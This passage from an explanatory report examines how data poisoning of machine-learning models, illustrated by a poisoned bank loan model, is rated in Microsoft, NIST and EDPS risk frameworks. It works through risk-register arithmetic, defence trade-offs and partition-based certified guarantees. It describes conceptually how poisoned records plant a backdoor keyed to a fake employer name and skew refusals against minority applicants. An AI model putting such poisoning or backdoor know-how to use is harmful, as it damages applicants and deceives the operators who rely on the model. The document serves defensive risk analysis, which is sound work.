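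Companies that receive reports of security flaws also have to rate their severity. Microsoft (2023) groups data poisoning and model poisoning as "model manipulation", a category based on the stage of development that the attacker interferes with. It rates manipulated responses, a separate category, as more severe if other people see the response or if it influences decisions about them. It does not currently accept reports of responses that affect only the attacker. Considering who is harmed would also help to rate poisoning, because the same number of false records can cause anything from a few odd answers to hundreds of wrongful refusals.

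### Separate measures in NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, has separate measures for validity, security and fairness. Organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable under Measure 2.5, evaluate its security and resilience under Measure 2.7, and evaluate fairness and bias under Measure 2.11. The framework mentions data poisoning as a common security concern.

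For the poisoned loan model, a bank could record the fall in accuracy under 2.5, the tampering under 2.7 and the refusals of minority applicants under 2.11. All three entries would be correct, but unless the bank linked them, a reader would see three problems with separate owners and might not notice that they came from the same poisoned records.

The framework warns against treating the properties in isolation. It says that an organisation may have to choose between making a model easier to interpret and protecting privacy, and that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data is sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. In these trade-offs, improving one property worsens another. Poisoning can worsen several properties at once, but a bank that planned only for trade-offs might expect a loss of accuracy to come with some gain elsewhere.

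NIST has also worked on the Cyber AI Profile, a companion to its general cybersecurity framework. It released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Such a profile can help a security team organise its work on poisoning, but measuring discrimination still falls under the broader AI framework.

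The attack index in NIST's taxonomy has the same gap. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, and add headings for misuse and the supply chain. They include no heading for fairness, so an attack that makes a model refuse one group would probably count as targeted poisoning, under integrity. For generative AI, data poisoning appears under both availability and integrity with the same identifier, so an analyst can count it once. Model poisoning has three identifiers under three headings, so an analyst who counted identifiers could count one attack three times. NIST has reported an error on the page where this index begins, and a later version may differ.

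### Where the EU's data-protection guidance puts poisoning

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) has separate chapters on fairness, accuracy and security. None of the risk headings mentions poisoning, but the introduction to the security chapter defines data poisoning and model poisoning and notes that either can introduce bias or make a system produce nonsense. Under the risk of personal-data breaches, the guidance adds that poisoning damages the integrity of data and can make the system malfunction.

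The measures listed under that risk include encryption, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, secure coding and stronger login checks. Some of these would keep an intruder away from the training data, but none would reveal false records from a supplier with legitimate access. More useful checks are in the fairness chapter, which recommends looking for outliers, comparing data with trusted sources, documenting where it came from and auditing it for bias. An institution that looked up poisoning only in the security chapter would miss these checks.

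The word "accuracy" could also cause confusion in a shared register. In data-protection law, it means the information held about a person is correct. The EDPS uses "statistical accuracy" for the share of a model's answers that are right. If an attacker changes a real customer's record from "repaid" to "defaulted", the record is inaccurate in the legal sense even if the model's statistical accuracy doesn't change.

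For rating risks, the guidance multiplies likelihood by severity and illustrates the result with this matrix:

| Severity | Unlikely | Low likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

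The guidance leaves the ratings to each institution and gives no rule for combining related risks, so the rating of a poisoning attack can depend on how the assessor enters it. If an assessor considers an attack unlikely and enters its effects on accuracy, fairness and security in separate rows, each with significant severity, all three rows are rated medium. If the assessor instead enters the attack once and judges its combined severity to be very significant, it is rated very high. An institution that accepts medium risks would accept the attack in the first case and have to act on it in the second.

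### The loan model's risk register

This example, with invented figures, shows what goes wrong when one attack occupies three rows. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone poisons the loan model's training data. The attack would make the model refuse 300 minority applicants who would have repaid. It would also plant a backdoor that approved any application naming a made-up employer.

| Row in the register | What the bank would lose | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
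|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Business from 300 good customers | 2% | €600,000 | €12,000 |
| Fairness | Compensation to the 300 applicants | 2% | €900,000 | €18,000 |
| Security | Fraudulent loans approved through the backdoor | 2% | €500,000 | €10,000 |
| Total | | | €2,000,000 | €40,000 |

If an analyst treats the rows as independent, the chance of at least one harm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 5.88%

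and the chance of all three is

0.02³ = 0.0008%

Both are wrong because the attack causes all three harms if it happens, and none of them occur if it doesn't. The chance of at least one harm and the chance of all three are therefore both 2%. The analyst would overestimate the chance of some harm almost threefold, and would expect the full €2 million loss once in 125,000 years instead of once in 50.

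The expected yearly loss is €40,000 in both cases. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not its parts are connected, so

0.02 × (€600,000 + €900,000 + €500,000) = €12,000 + €18,000 + €10,000

A bank would not notice the mistake from this figure alone, but it would when deciding how much money to set aside for a bad year. The standard deviation of the yearly loss, which measures how far the loss tends to vary from its average, is €280,000 when the harms occur together and about €167,000 when they are independent. The bank has a 2% chance of losing more than €1.5 million in a year if the harms have a common cause, but would almost never lose that much if they were independent.

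The expected loss is too high if two rows include the same cost. The lost business and the compensation both arise from the 300 refusals, but they are different costs, so both belong in the total. Suppose the fairness team also includes the €600,000 of lost business in its row, because discrimination caused it. The fairness row then rises to €1.5 million, the total to €2.6 million and the expected yearly loss to €52,000, which is 30% too high. A reader who adds up the people in the accuracy and fairness rows would also count 600 victims instead of 300.

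### One cause with linked consequences

These errors disappear if the bank makes the attack the main entry and lists its consequences underneath. Each consequence has a chance of following from the attack, and the expected loss is

expected loss = q · Σ rᵢ · Lᵢ

Here q is the yearly chance of the attack, rᵢ is the chance that consequence i follows if the attack happens, and Lᵢ is the additional cost of that consequence. In the example, q is 2% and every rᵢ is 100%. If the attacker used the backdoor in only half of such attacks, rᵢ for that consequence would be 50% and the expected loss would fall to €35,000.

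**Cause: poisoned training records, 2% chance each year**

| Consequence | Chance if the attack happens | People not yet counted | Additional cost | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused | 100% | 300 | €600,000 | Share of good applicants approved, using trusted records |
| Refusals concentrated in the minority | 100% | 0 (the same 300) | €900,000 | The same share, compared between groups |
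| Fraudulent applications approved | 100% | 0 | €500,000 | Investigation of defaults, search for triggers |
| Whole attack | | 300 | €2,000,000 | |

The bank counts each person once but can record several harms to the same person. If the attack also exposed the financial records of 2,000 people, including 100 of the 300 refused applicants, the number affected would be 300 + 2,000 − 100 = 2,200. For the 100 people in both groups, the register should include both the refusal and the exposure of their records.

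Money is a poor measure of what the refused applicants lose, so the number of people wrongly refused needs its own column. A bank that expected few complaints might estimate compensation at close to zero, but 300 people would still have been wrongly refused. The layout also fits the test in Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk.

An economic crisis could also make the model less accurate and less fair, and the bank might see the same refusals without any attack. The bank should list each cause separately, with its own probability and consequences, and should not add the probability of a crisis to the 2% for poisoning.

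Listing the cause once also changes which protective measures look worthwhile. Suppose checking the source of every training record would cost €15,000 a year and halve the chance of poisoning, saving €20,000 a year in expected losses. If three teams each considered only their own row, they would see savings of €6,000, €9,000 and €5,000, and none would pay for the check.

### Defences that move the risk elsewhere

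A protective measure can reduce one risk and increase another, so its side effects belong in the risk register too. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) reviewed research on such interactions in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, and propose that many of them arise from overfitting and memorisation, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns. A model often has to learn about a small group from a few examples. Poison also tends to consist of a few unusual examples, so a defence that weakens their influence may also weaken the influence of the group's examples.

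Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, is an example. In its basic form, it guarantees that

P(result with k poisoned records) ≤ e^(kε) · P(result without them)

Here ε is the privacy setting, and a smaller value means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, ten poisoned records can make any particular result at most 2.7 times as likely. With 100 records, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, which is no protection in practice. The defence therefore works against small amounts of poison. However, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that differential privacy reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

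Defending a model against one attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that image classifiers trained to withstand altered inputs became more vulnerable to backdoors. Likewise, fairness constraints can make a model easier to poison, and robust aggregation in federated learning can exclude honest participants with unusual data.

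The bank can use the loan register to judge whether such a defence is worth having. Suppose it deletes unusual training records, which cuts the chance of poisoning from 2% to 1%. But some of the deleted records describe genuine minority customers, and without them the model wrongly refuses ten more minority applicants every year.

| | No cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful refusals from poisoning | 6 a year | 3 a year |
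| Wrongful refusals caused by cleaning | 0 | 10 a year |
| Total | 6 a year | 13 a year |

If each refusal cost the bank €5,000 in lost business and compensation, the cleaning would cost €50,000 a year and save €20,000 in expected losses from poisoning. The bank might still choose the cleaning if one bad year could ruin the business, but it would be protecting itself at the expense of minority applicants. A security team that measured only the chance of an attack would record the cleaning as a success.

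Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of time and computing power. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents a method for predicting which combinations will work. The method was right for 81% of 30 previously untested combinations. That is accurate enough to narrow down the options, but because about one prediction in five was wrong, a bank would still have to test each combination it chose on its own model, measuring accuracy, fairness and security.

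### Guarantees from dividing the data

Most defences have only passed tests against known attacks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one that guarantees some of a model's answers against any attack that adds or removes a limited number of training records. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of several separate parts, based on the record's contents.
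2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. The models vote on each new case, and the majority decides.

An added record goes into only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose nine models consider a loan application, and seven vote to approve it and two to refuse. Two poisoned records could at worst turn two approvals into refusals, leaving a vote of five to four for approval. A third could reverse the decision. In general, with two possible answers and an odd number of models, the decision is safe against

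(votes for the winner − votes for the loser) / 2

poisoned records, rounded down. For a vote of seven to two, that is 5/2, or two records. For a vote of five to four, it is zero. Altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, because the altered record may go into a different part.

Levine and Feizi guaranteed at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 more varied training images, the guarantee covered only nine added images. Splitting the training data into more parts allows more models to vote but gives each model less data, so the models make more mistakes and disagree more often.

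That drawback can seriously affect a small group. If a lender's training data includes 200 minority customers who repaid and the lender divides it into 50 parts, each model is trained on only about four of them. The models are then likely to disagree about minority applicants, and close votes have weak guarantees or none. The guarantee also covers only whether poisoned records can change an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If all nine models wrongly refuse an applicant, the guarantee only ensures that four poisoned records could not change that refusal.

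Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the vote is correct and a given amount of poison cannot change it. This is usually an average over everyone. Suppose it is 88% for the 10,000 applicants in the loan example. The remaining 1,200 applicants have no guarantee of a correct decision, and they could include all 1,000 minority applicants. If C is the overall certified accuracy and p is the group's share of applicants, the average guarantees the group a certified accuracy of only

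1 − (1 − C) / p

or zero if the result is negative. To be sure from the average alone that at least half of a 10% minority had a guaranteed correct decision, the bank would need an overall certified accuracy of 95%. For a 2% minority, it would need 99%.

The bank can calculate certified accuracy separately for each group, since the method gives a guarantee for each application. This requires trusted test labels and enough applicants from each group. The result would show whether the guarantee protected minority applicants. If it did not, the bank could collect more data about them.

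The method has limits whatever test data is used. If all the models start from the same pre-trained model and someone has tampered with it, the tampering can affect every vote. The number of models also limits the guarantee. With 1,001 models, even a unanimous decision is safe against only 500 poisoned records, while an insider who could replace 1% of a lender's two million past loans would control 20,000 records.
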